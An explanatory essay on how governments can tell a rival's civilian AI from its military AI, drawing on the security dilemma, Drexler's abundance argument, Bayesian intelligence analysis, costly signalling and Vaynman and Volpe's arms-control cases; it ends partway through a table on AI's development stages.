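# Telling a Rival's Economic AI from Its Military AI

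## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The same AI that could raise economic growth, speed up science and automate work could also help armed forces design weapons, break into computer networks and run automated units. A government that sees a rival invest heavily in AI therefore has to judge what the investment is for. How well it can judge depends on civil-military distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for civilian or military ends. The subject draws on older ideas about how states come to fear one another, and on a newer hope that AI might make everyone so rich that fighting would no longer seem worthwhile.

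### One building, many uses

Suppose a state builds one of the largest data centres in the world and announces that its manufacturers, hospitals and universities will use it. A rival government asks its analysts what the data centre is for. They can find out a good deal from a distance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group combines commercial satellite images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's electrical capacity, cost and compute. Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. The group's *AI data centers* pages list a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre in China and what it reveals about the country's "compute gap".

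All of these are quantities, but the analysts' government wants to know what the sites are used for. Epoch AI notes in *Data centers* that owners of such sites may use them to experiment on, train and deploy models, which describes both a drug company's work and a navy's.

General-purpose AI makes it harder to tell a rival's economic AI from its military AI. The term refers to models that perform many kinds of task and that users can adapt cheaply to new ones. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, calls them foundation models and says developers make them in two steps. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge from enormous datasets and takes a great deal of compute. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular job with far less data, so a military user could take a model that someone else pre-trained for civilian purposes and convert it at low cost. The user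 would need the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them can run and adapt the model. Hickey adds that the files are fairly small, which makes a transfer or theft hard to detect.

Governments have already acted on judgements about what a data centre is for. In early March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, as Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Several large banks, two payments firms and a ride-hailing and delivery platform suffered disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military workloads there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, which no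 satellite image could have confirmed or refuted.

### The hope that abundance weakens the motive for conflict

One response is that the rival should worry less, because a world with very productive AI has much less worth fighting over. The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a wide range of services, gave this argument its best-known form. He presented it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, and developed it in a 2024 essay with the same title. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

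Suppose two states each hold half of a stock of resources totaling 1. While the stock is fixed, whatever one gains, the other loses. If it grows by half, to 1.5, an even split gives each state 0.75. But if one state takes 90 percent, it gets 1.35 and leaves its rival with 0.15, less than the 0.5 the rival started with, so the rival has strong reason to resist. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, even the loser of a 90-to-10 split gets 100, two hundred times its original holding.

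Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, a common way to express diminishing returns, so every doubling adds the same value. With natural logarithms, an even split gives each state a gain of about 0.41 from the small expansion and 6.91 from the thousandfold one. Taking 90 percent rather than half adds 0.59 in either case. Taking the larger share therefore more than doubles a state's gain when growth is modest, but adds less than a tenth when growth is vast.

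The gain from the extra share is still 0.59, though, so a state with strictly logarithmic utility would want it exactly as much as before. Drexler concedes this in a footnote to the 2024 essay and adds the psychological claim that most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall that has yet to arrive.

His other argument is that grabs provoke resistance and can fail, which doesn't depend on psychology. Assume, for illustration, that a state whose grab fails loses all of the growth and ends up where it began. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 41 percent in the small expansion, or about 92 percent in the thousandfold expansion. A war that also destroyed what the state already had would raise the required chance further.

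Drexler's argument requires leaders to see the expansion coming and treat it as a single decision, because they would never face the thousandfold choice in a long run of ordinary annual budgets. He suggests that people who care about rank might accept unchanged ratios of wealth if everyone's absolute standard of living soared, but grants that the value some place on power over others "remains problematic". He also asserts that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security, but leaves the demonstration for elsewhere. The 2018 talk contains a blunter remark on why anyone minds a neighbour's wealth and security: "Because those tend to be used at our expense."

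### The objection

The main objection is that the capability that produces economic gains could also produce military superiority. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Their example is that algorithms that optimise supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones.

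Drexler's own account of where abundance comes from explains how the objection works. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he traces the coming wealth to a general capacity to design, develop, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and at scale. His examples include manufacturing, robotics, renewable energy and defence systems. A state with that capacity has a large latent capability, meaning that it could later build military power from assets that are civilian today. Its neighbours may start counting that potential power before it has built any weapons.

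At the extreme, they fear a decisive advantage, a military lead so large that the rival could neither resist nor deter its holder. Drexler warns that if one power became confident of gaining such a lead, an adversary might see an existential threat that calls for a pre-emptive strike. Others doubt that such a lead is possible. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even artificial general intelligence, a still undefined level of AI that would match people at most valuable work, could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a government that wrongly expects to be disarmed may still decide to attack first.

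*Coercive Cooperation* (2025), a later Drexler essay, presents both the hope and the fear in one table of payoffs. If two powers cooperate on defensive security, each gets 95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the first gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble between those extremes. Abundance explains why winning is worth only 5 points more than cooperating, but it doesn't make losing any less bad.

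Taken literally, seeking domination is still the better choice on these numbers. Against a cooperative rival it yields 100 instead of 95, and against a hostile one any chance of winning beats a certain −100. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Drexler expects mutual confidence and informed choice to outweigh the 5-point gain from seeking domination, and perhaps they would. But confidence requires each side to have some idea of which move the other is making, which the analysts looking at the data centre lack.

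### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this predicament in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Because no authority above states can enforce their promises, even governments that are content with what they have may arm against each other. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but any fleet able to do that could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade.

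The same thing can happen with civilian infrastructure. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author reckoned that a British line would bring a "defensive advantage" and a Russian line an "offensive advantage", and that if both powers built, the two lines would cancel each other out at considerable expense. On this reasoning he favoured building. He never considered that neither side might build, and he didn't explain why a British railway would be defensive but a Russian one offensive.

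Jervis thought that, of all the payoffs, the loss a state would suffer if exploited does the most to intensify the dilemma. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait for clearer evidence, while one that could not will react to the first ambiguous sign. He then identified two variables that make the dilemma milder or more severe and that together give four possible worlds. The first is the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

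| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma persists, but peaceful states can often find levels of arms that both can live with |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, though aggression remains possible; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

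Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 resembled the top left box and that most of history belonged in the top right. He argued that when observers can tell postures apart, peaceful states can recognise each other, get advance notice of an aggressor's plans, and agree to ban weapons suited to attack. His nuclear example shows how much can depend on a technical detail. Land-based missiles could destroy an enemy's cities in retaliation or its missiles in a first strike, so their number revealed little about intent. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, so a state could build plenty of them without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate.

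Many practitioners doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, answered that many weapons clearly belonged to one category or the other, even if no precise line divided them. Much of the current debate about AI repeats this disagreement.

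Drexler builds directly on Jervis in *Coercive Cooperation*, arguing that advanced AI could move the world from the top left box to the bottom right by verifying which forces are defensive and by producing defences on a huge scale. Until then, he thinks, deep uncertainty makes pursuing deterrence "indistinguishable" in practice from pursuing offensive superiority.

### Why the civil-military question comes first

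Jervis's variables apply to weapons and military postures, and a data centre is neither. Hickey asks whether a state should classify another state's computing resources as offensive or defensive, and finds that the question has no clear meaning at that stage. A state has to establish that a capability serves military ends before asking which ones. The civil-military question also arises at every stage of development, from research through testing to deployment, while the offence-defence question arises only at some. Vaynman and Volpe made the civil-military question central to their earlier work on arms control.

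Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons still matters after analysts have separated a rival's military AI from its civilian AI, because an air-defence network and a bomber fleet are both military. But if analysts cannot make that separation, they have no list of weapons to which they could apply his distinction. They must either ignore the rival's AI economy or treat all of it as potential military force.

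AI also removes a clue that states used to rely on. Jervis observed that railways and ports alarm a rival more when they have no commercial value, because then only a military motive can explain them. An AI data centre nearly always has commercial value. As Hickey points out, chips are used in phones, games and finance as well as weapons. Any government can therefore give a believable civilian reason for wanting more of them.

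### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

People who say that economic and military AI are indistinguishable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The example of the Seistan railway helps to distinguish the three meanings.

They may mean that the capability is the same. The railway track that carries grain also carries troops, and an inspector who walked every mile of it would find no distinctly military part. Hickey gives similar examples for AI: a model that assists with medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could be turned to intelligence analysis. Because this is a claim about the technology, better spying will not weaken it. Proof that the military task needs something extra, such as special data, skills or hardware, would weaken it.

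Or they may mean that the uses differ but outsiders cannot observe the difference. Railway use is easy to observe, since anyone nearby can tell a troop train from a grain train. Data centre use is much harder. A simulation of a turbine and a simulation of a warhead are different programs, but from outside both show up as heat and electricity use. Amazon's site in Bahrain raised this problem, because the people who knew whether it hosted American military work were not discussing it. Access can help outsiders tell the uses apart, which it cannot do when the capability itself is the same. That access might come from inspectors or from attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its state or the software it ran. With either method, an owner who proves what a machine is doing may reveal more than it wants to.

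The remaining possibility is that everyone knows the present use but nobody knows the future one. Suppose the state opens its data centre to foreign inspectors, who confirm that every chip is being used for work on crop yields and new alloys. Their report is accurate, but the state could change how it uses the chips once they leave. As Jervis stressed, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors; minds change, new people come to power, and new opportunities turn up. How much this should worry a rival depends on the time and cost of conversion, which means turning a civilian capability into a usable military one. If conversion would take five years, the state's neighbours have time to notice and respond, but if it would take a weekend, the inspectors' report is worth very little within days.

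## How a state judges a rival's intentions from ambiguous evidence

A government whose analysts report a rival's new data centre already has an opinion of that rival. The report shifts the opinion by a little or a lot, and the government then decides whether to act on it. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century, gives the size of the shift that a piece of evidence justifies. The CIA tested the rule in the 1960s, as its analyst Jack Zlotnick explained in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. He wrote it like this:

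R = P × L

The revised odds of a hypothesis, R, are the prior odds, P, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, L. L is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move up to a border when war is coming as when it isn't, L is 2, and a report of such a move doubles the odds of war. Even dramatic evidence barely changes the odds if its L is close to 1.

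### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the government initially sees a 20 percent chance that the rival's AI programme aims at military dominance, which is odds of 0.25. A rival with that aim would be 95 percent likely to build huge data centres, but a rival without it would still be 90 percent likely to build them for economic growth. The likelihood ratio, L, is therefore 95/90, or about 1.06. Seeing the data centres raises the odds to about 0.264, and the probability from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

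Suppose the analysts instead look for a distinctively military sign, such as cables linking the site to a missile command. They expect to find it in 80 percent of programmes aimed at dominance and in 5 percent of others.

| What the analysts observe | Chance if the aim is dominance | Chance if it is not | L | Belief moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre build-out | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
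| No build-out | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Distinctive military sign | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| No such sign | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 5% |

The build-out fits the hostile explanation almost perfectly, but it fits the innocent one nearly as well. An analyst who checked only the hostile explanation would be alarmed. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a CIA guide to method, has analysts draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, which makes it harder to forget to check the innocent explanation too.

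A rival's decision not to build data centres would be better evidence of its intentions than a decision to build them, because it would roughly halve the odds that its aims are military. But hardly any government would decide against building them, so analysts will seldom see this evidence.

### When to hedge

Hedging means taking precautions short of war, such as dispersing forces, hardening networks or spending more on one's own military AI. A simple rule is to hedge when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss it would bring, exceeds the cost of hedging. If the loss is ten times that cost, the threshold is 10 percent. A government at 21 percent hedges, and one at 5 percent doesn't. (The rule assumes that hedging works. If it averted only half the loss, the threshold would double.)

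On these numbers, the government would have hedged whether or not the rival had built anything, because its estimate started at 20 percent and would have fallen only to 11 percent if the rival had built nothing. Its decision could change only if it searched for the distinctive sign and didn't find it.

A state that fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage expects a larger loss if it fails to hedge. If that loss is a hundred times the cost of hedging, the threshold for hedging drops to 1 percent, and a search that finds nothing but leaves a 5 percent chance of a hostile programme no longer meets it. To lower the chance from 20 percent to 1 percent, the analysts would need a search that catches about 96 percent of hostile programmes instead of 80 percent.

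A government needs to be surer before choosing a response that would do it more harm. If bombing the rival's data centres would do 80 percent as much harm as the loss it was meant to prevent, the government would have to be more than 80 percent sure before doing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". It doesn't rule this out, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either power might accept such a risk if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage.

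### Allowing for later conversion

Suppose the search finds nothing, and the government lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival is hiding military use today to 5 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the rival will later convert a programme that is civilian now, the total risk is 5 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 95 percent, or 14.5 percent, which is over the threshold again. Perfect inspections would cut the 5 percent to zero but still leave a 10 percent risk, exactly at the threshold.

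The government need not give the 10 percent full weight if conversion would be slow and visible, because it could then put off most of the expense until conversion began.

Zlotnick ran into the same difficulty with evidence that ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. He wrote that even if an analyst believed them, no government's assurance is "a commitment for all eternity". Evidence about a rival's policy is therefore worth less even a month later.

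### Costly signals

The rival can also try to change the analysts' minds. Announcing that its programme is peaceful is easy, and a hostile government would announce the same. The rival needs what signalling theory calls a costly signal, an action that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. The action's likelihood ratio is far from 1 because a hostile state is much less likely to take it than a peaceful one.

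Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to be punished later, typically by voters, if they break their word. They sink costs when they bear the cost up front, for example by mobilising troops. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that the cost that matters is the one a dishonest sender would bear. An honest government that has only tied its hands bears no cost, because it keeps its word.

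*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) applied the idea to mistrust between states. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model with two types of player. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while its partner cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are swapped. Either type gets 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if it cooperates and its partner doesn't. If hostile players always defect, a benign player should cooperate only when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be benign.

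Kydd gets around this by adding a preliminary round with smaller stakes. When those stakes are moderate, benign players risk cooperating and hostile ones take what they can get, so their actions identify their types (a separating outcome). When the stakes are tiny, hostile players also have reason to cooperate, so that they can cheat later. When the stakes are very large, wary benign players also refuse to cooperate. If every type acts alike (a pooling outcome), L is 1 and the players learn nothing about each other's type.

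In theory, a suitable first round exists no matter how deep the mistrust is. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums and guessed each other's type as they played. Cooperation was more informative when it cost players more. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much.

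But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs in which both players were benign ended up in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. The experimenters told everyone the exact odds and payoffs. No government knows these about its rivals, so the experiment was an easy test for the theory.

### Why an AI build-out reveals so little

An AI build-out is a pooling action, meaning that states with different intentions tend to take it. Hickey expects states to want general-purpose models throughout their economies to raise productivity. Both a government bent on conquest and one that cares only about hospitals want growth, because it can pay for either weapons or hospitals. The 95 and 90 percent in the example reflect this shared incentive.

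Peaceful conduct during the build-out may not help much in judging a state's intentions either. Yoder points out that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is still weak, since acting on those aims early could provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. He thinks this is partly why American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s, because even a China that meant to overturn the existing order would have cooperated with it for the time being. A state that expects AI to make it much stronger has the same incentive to wait.

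Unfriendly conduct can be ambiguous too. Yoder notes that China's push for control in the South China Sea might be about natural resources or national identity, which matter little to Washington, or about military power and trade routes, which matter a great deal. A state with wide ambitions will claim to have narrow ones.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. They think sinking costs to signal restraint wouldn't work. An aggressive United States would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it could go on to dominate everyone else, so it would make the same sacrifices and wait.

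Tying hands, for example by publicly declaring limits on military AI, is also a weak signal here. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dominant country might not care what foreigners think. An adversary may also suspect that even sincere leaders would grow more aggressive as they neared dominance.

Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state put up something valuable that it keeps if it behaves well. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would therefore give up little by agreeing to this unless it planned to attack. But a quantity of chips that looks enormous today might be trivial compared with the gains from a decisive advantage, and Patell and Guest think Washington is very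 unlikely to accept any such arrangement now.

A state can make a rival's intentions harder to judge by the way it responds to the rival's behaviour. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which one state treats another well or badly depending closely on how the other behaves. Hostile states then cooperate to earn better treatment. This is useful in the short run, but it leaves the first state less able to tell which states are hostile.

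### Where the model strains

Bayes' theorem does not supply the 20 percent prior. After seeing the same build-out, a government that began at 5 percent would stay close to 5 percent and do nothing, while one that began at 50 percent would move to 51 and hedge as it already planned to. When the evidence is this weak, the decision depends on the prior, which comes from past wars, ideology and domestic politics. Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office faced much the same problem when he assessed Germany's rise in 1907.

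Political assumptions also affect what analysts count as evidence. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst who assumes this will see signs of military intent in a product that its developers regard as civilian.

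A CIA exercise shows how much the starting odds can matter. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how the agency, in 1967, replayed the approach to the Cuban missile crisis using the evidence available in 1962. The analysts started at odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. The evidence brought the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. If the analysts had started at 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have brought them only to 10 to 1 against. They also already knew that the Soviet Union had sent the missiles, which may have helped them interpret the evidence.

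Zlotnick suggested that analysts might do best to report how far the odds had moved. A government could then see that something was changing even if it distrusted the starting figure.

The replay also shows that modest clues add up. If the signs are independent, four of them, each one and a half times as likely in a hostile programme as in a non-hostile one, would raise the estimated probability of hostility from 20 percent to about 56 percent. But a tenth data centre built under the same national plan adds almost no evidence beyond the first nine. Zlotnick's team grouped related reports to avoid counting the same event twice.

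People may update their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. In University of Michigan experiments, participants' own readings of the evidence implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but they typically settled on 2 to 1. When their readings implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they said about 6 to 1. A government that behaves like this will be slow both to notice a threat and to accept reassurance.

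When both sides hedge, the result can be fairly mild. Both hostile states and frightened but peaceful ones take precautions, so a rival that reasons carefully should learn little from them. The danger is that each side repeats the reasoning of the Seistan memorandum and regards only its own precautions as defensive. Yoder describes the American response to China's rise as competitive hedging short of war. He also suggests that limited containment, applied whatever the rising state does, could make that state's behaviour easier to interpret, because a hostile state that will meet some opposition anyway has less to gain from pretending to be peaceful.

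Reassurance doesn't have to be complete, either. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary will fear the worst only if it believes that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose, again for illustration, that the adversary gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The combined probability is 12.5 percent, just above the 10 percent threshold for hedging. Lowering any one of the three below 40 percent would bring the combined probability under that threshold.

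## What makes military use of a technology easy or hard to tell from civilian use

Analysts can look for a distinctively military sign only if the technology produces one. Battleships had large-calibre guns and heavy armour, which no merchant ship carried. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations gives no such sign, because the same plant can enrich uranium for bombs. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain these differences and their effect on arms control. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so that label predicts very little. They therefore asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how much else outsiders would learn from an inspection.

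An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, without exposing unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call these the detection problem and the disclosure problem. Low distinguishability between military and civilian uses of a technology makes detection harder. High integration, meaning that the technology is used widely and deeply across the armed forces and the civilian economy, makes disclosure more dangerous. A government judging a rival only from a distance needs only distinguishability. Integration starts to matter when watching from a distance fails and the rival has to decide whether to admit inspectors.

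### How outsiders tell the uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe score distinguishability on four attributes. One is physical properties, which include size, shape and anything else a sensor could pick up. Warships score high on this attribute, but germs score low because many agents with both medical and military uses are microscopic.

The development pathway is the route from design to finished product. Torpedoes come from factories that make only military goods, so the factory itself is a clue to military use. The factory is not a useful clue when the same equipment makes both military and civilian versions of a product.

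Doctrine and deployment cover where and how a state uses what it has built. Two rockets with similar engines are easy to tell apart if one stands on a launch pad for days and the other sits in an underground silo.

The last attribute is how quickly a civilian technology can be converted to military use. Slow conversion gives outsiders more time to notice. Air defence is easier to tell from civilian technology on this measure, because its requirements are so demanding that adapting civilian radar and rockets is rarely practical.

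Physical properties and development help show whether military and civilian capabilities are the same. Deployment affects whether outsiders can observe how the technology is used, and conversion speed affects how long an assessment will stay accurate. When these attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them and give a single score of high or low.

### Why wide use makes inspection dangerous

Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost, which they adapted from economists' work on technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of developing and fielding one more unit, and cheap technologies tend to spread. They score the armed forces and the civilian economy separately because a technology's integration can differ between the two. For example, armies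 use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it mostly for avalanche control.

Wide use of a technology makes inspection riskier for the host, as the example of drones shows. Suppose two states consider limiting armed drones and opening their civilian drone factories to each other's inspectors. The inspectors would find out whether the factories are secretly making armed drones. They may also find weaknesses that the civilian drones share with the host's surveillance drones, learn how fast the host could expand production in a war and which buildings to bomb to prevent it, and pick up trade secrets about commercial power systems. A host that expects this will probably refuse to open its factories.

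Combining the two scores gives four situations:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement. Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Disclosure is the main problem, and states can limit or avoid inspections. Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Detection is the main problem, and states can often accept close inspection. Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons, long-range rockets before 1970 | "Dead zone": both problems are severe. Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles |

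### The historical record

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology they could identify that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform. They found 24 technologies, several of which changed category as they developed, making 29 episodes in total. For each episode, they compiled a case file and scored the attributes, then examined whether governments had reached an agreement, how they planned to monitor it and what had worried the negotiators.

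Both episodes in the most favourable category produced agreements, but only one of the five in the dead zone did, the one involving biotechnology. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme behind civilian biotechnology.

In sixteen episodes, military use of the technology was easy to tell from civilian use, but the technology had many uses. States often reached agreements in these cases by keeping inspectors out or restricting where they could go. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. In the remaining six episodes, military use was hard to tell from civilian use, but the technology had few uses. Governments reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons but not on early rockets, early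 firearms or hypersonic vehicles.

Five episodes are a small sample for a claim about a dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also scored the episodes using their own judgement, although they published their scoring rules and case files. Rockets and satellites are a better test than the totals, because each technology changed category while the same two rivals were negotiating.

### Rockets became easier to tell apart

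In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. Rockets for launching satellites complicated the plan. A 1962 American intelligence estimate had found that the Soviet military and space programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities".

Washington's proposal would have left space launches unlimited but required each side to declare its rocket factories, announce launches in advance, let observers see each rocket before lift-off and explain what every booster was for. These rules were meant to prevent a state from stockpiling space boosters and later turning them into missiles. Moscow refused inspections, and the proposal failed.

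By 1971 American analysts could easily tell missiles from space rockets. The United States and the Soviet Union had moved their missiles from open launch pads into hardened silos at remote sites. Missiles tended to use solid fuel, which let crews fire them at short notice. Space rockets grew larger, mostly kept using liquid fuel, and spent days on well-known pads, often waiting for good weather. In the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections. Later treaties provided for missile inspections but did not require access to civilian space launches.

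Neither side dug silos to reassure the other. They wanted missiles that would survive an attack, and the clearer distinction was a by-product.

Other things had also changed by the 1970s. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, their forces had become more equal, and reconnaissance satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate credited visible differences between the rockets, not better cameras. But an observer has to see a silo to use it as evidence, and their own case file notes that satellites made these differences increasingly visible.

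The 1964 failure also had more than one cause. Moscow expected to catch up and didn't want to lock in its disadvantage. American officials privately doubted that they wanted inspectors in their own plants, partly because inspections might reveal details of their warheads. This is a disclosure problem in a technology that Vaynman and Volpe class as having few uses. The case is good evidence that being able to tell the rockets apart removed one obstacle to agreement, but weaker evidence that this obstacle was the decisive one.

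The distinction between space rockets and missiles could fade again. Iran used solid-fuelled rockets for both satellite and missile work in 2022, and Iran and China have launched satellites from mobile launchers. Turning a space rocket into a long-range missile would still take considerable modification, and observers have so far been able to tell the two kinds of launch apart.

### Satellites became harder to tell apart

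Early satellites could do so little that their purpose was fairly obvious, and a weather satellite on a fixed orbit could not quickly become a weapon. Many spy satellites flew over the poles because the Earth's rotation then brought a new strip of territory into view on each pass. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet satellite's type from public information.

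The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, had no inspections. American officials thought their own intelligence would be enough. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, since missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply, so the treaty was easy to trust.

In the 1970s, crewed spaceflight shifted from Moon landings to space stations, and civilian spacecraft became capable of many more kinds of manoeuvre near other objects in orbit. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Some Soviet analysts feared the American Space Shuttle would drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow or attack Soviet satellites. The CIA thought the Mir space station would give the Soviet military civilian cover for weapons research. Satellites also came into use in ordinary military operations, shipping and surveying.

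The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans insisted that it was civilian, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because other spacecraft had an inherent ability to attack satellites. It said inspections might help, but could expose sensitive information and harm civilian uses of space.

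Some historians blame the failure of the anti-satellite talks on the collapse in superpower relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The timing fits Vaynman and Volpe's explanation better, because the talks had stalled before the invasion. The same two governments also signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979. In 1987 they accepted elaborate inspections for intermediate-range missiles but still couldn't agree on anti-satellite weapons.

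A stronger objection is that satellites became much more attractive targets once they were guiding conventional forces. The superpowers may therefore have grown less willing to give up anti-satellite weapons just as a ban was becoming harder to verify, and the historical record is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Inspectors can watch nuclear fuel

Military production of nuclear fuel is hard to tell from civilian production by all four tests. Plants that make fuel for reactors can also make the core of a bomb, and weapons and energy programmes take much the same steps until late on. A 1963 American estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Once a state has enough enriched uranium or plutonium, it can switch quickly from civilian to military use.

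The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left fuel production legal, on condition that states without nuclear weapons admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1965, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had told the White House that inspectors at a centrifuge plant would have continuous access to the perimeter of the process buildings. There they would measure the electricity and uranium going in, and the enriched product and waste uranium coming out. They could find a mismatch, which would suggest that someone had diverted material, without studying the centrifuges.

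States could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from most other industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not raise fears about the country's other industries or its armed forces. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

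The inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until the early 1990s, and the agency then sought wider powers to look for hidden sites. They had mainly failed to find facilities, which is a different task from working out what a known facility is for.

Inspectors can account for uranium by weighing what enters and leaves a facility. AI would be harder to account for in this way, because compute leaves nothing comparable to weigh and an owner can copy model weights without losing the original.

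### Where AI's military uses become visible

Hickey applies the theory to general-purpose AI. In his "GPT dilemma," the models that raise civilian productivity will also strengthen armed forces, so a rival has to work out why a state is adopting them. His main addition is to rate distinguishability separately at each stage between raw inputs and use.

| Stage | Element | How easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use |
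|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Data | Low |
| | Compute | Low to medium |
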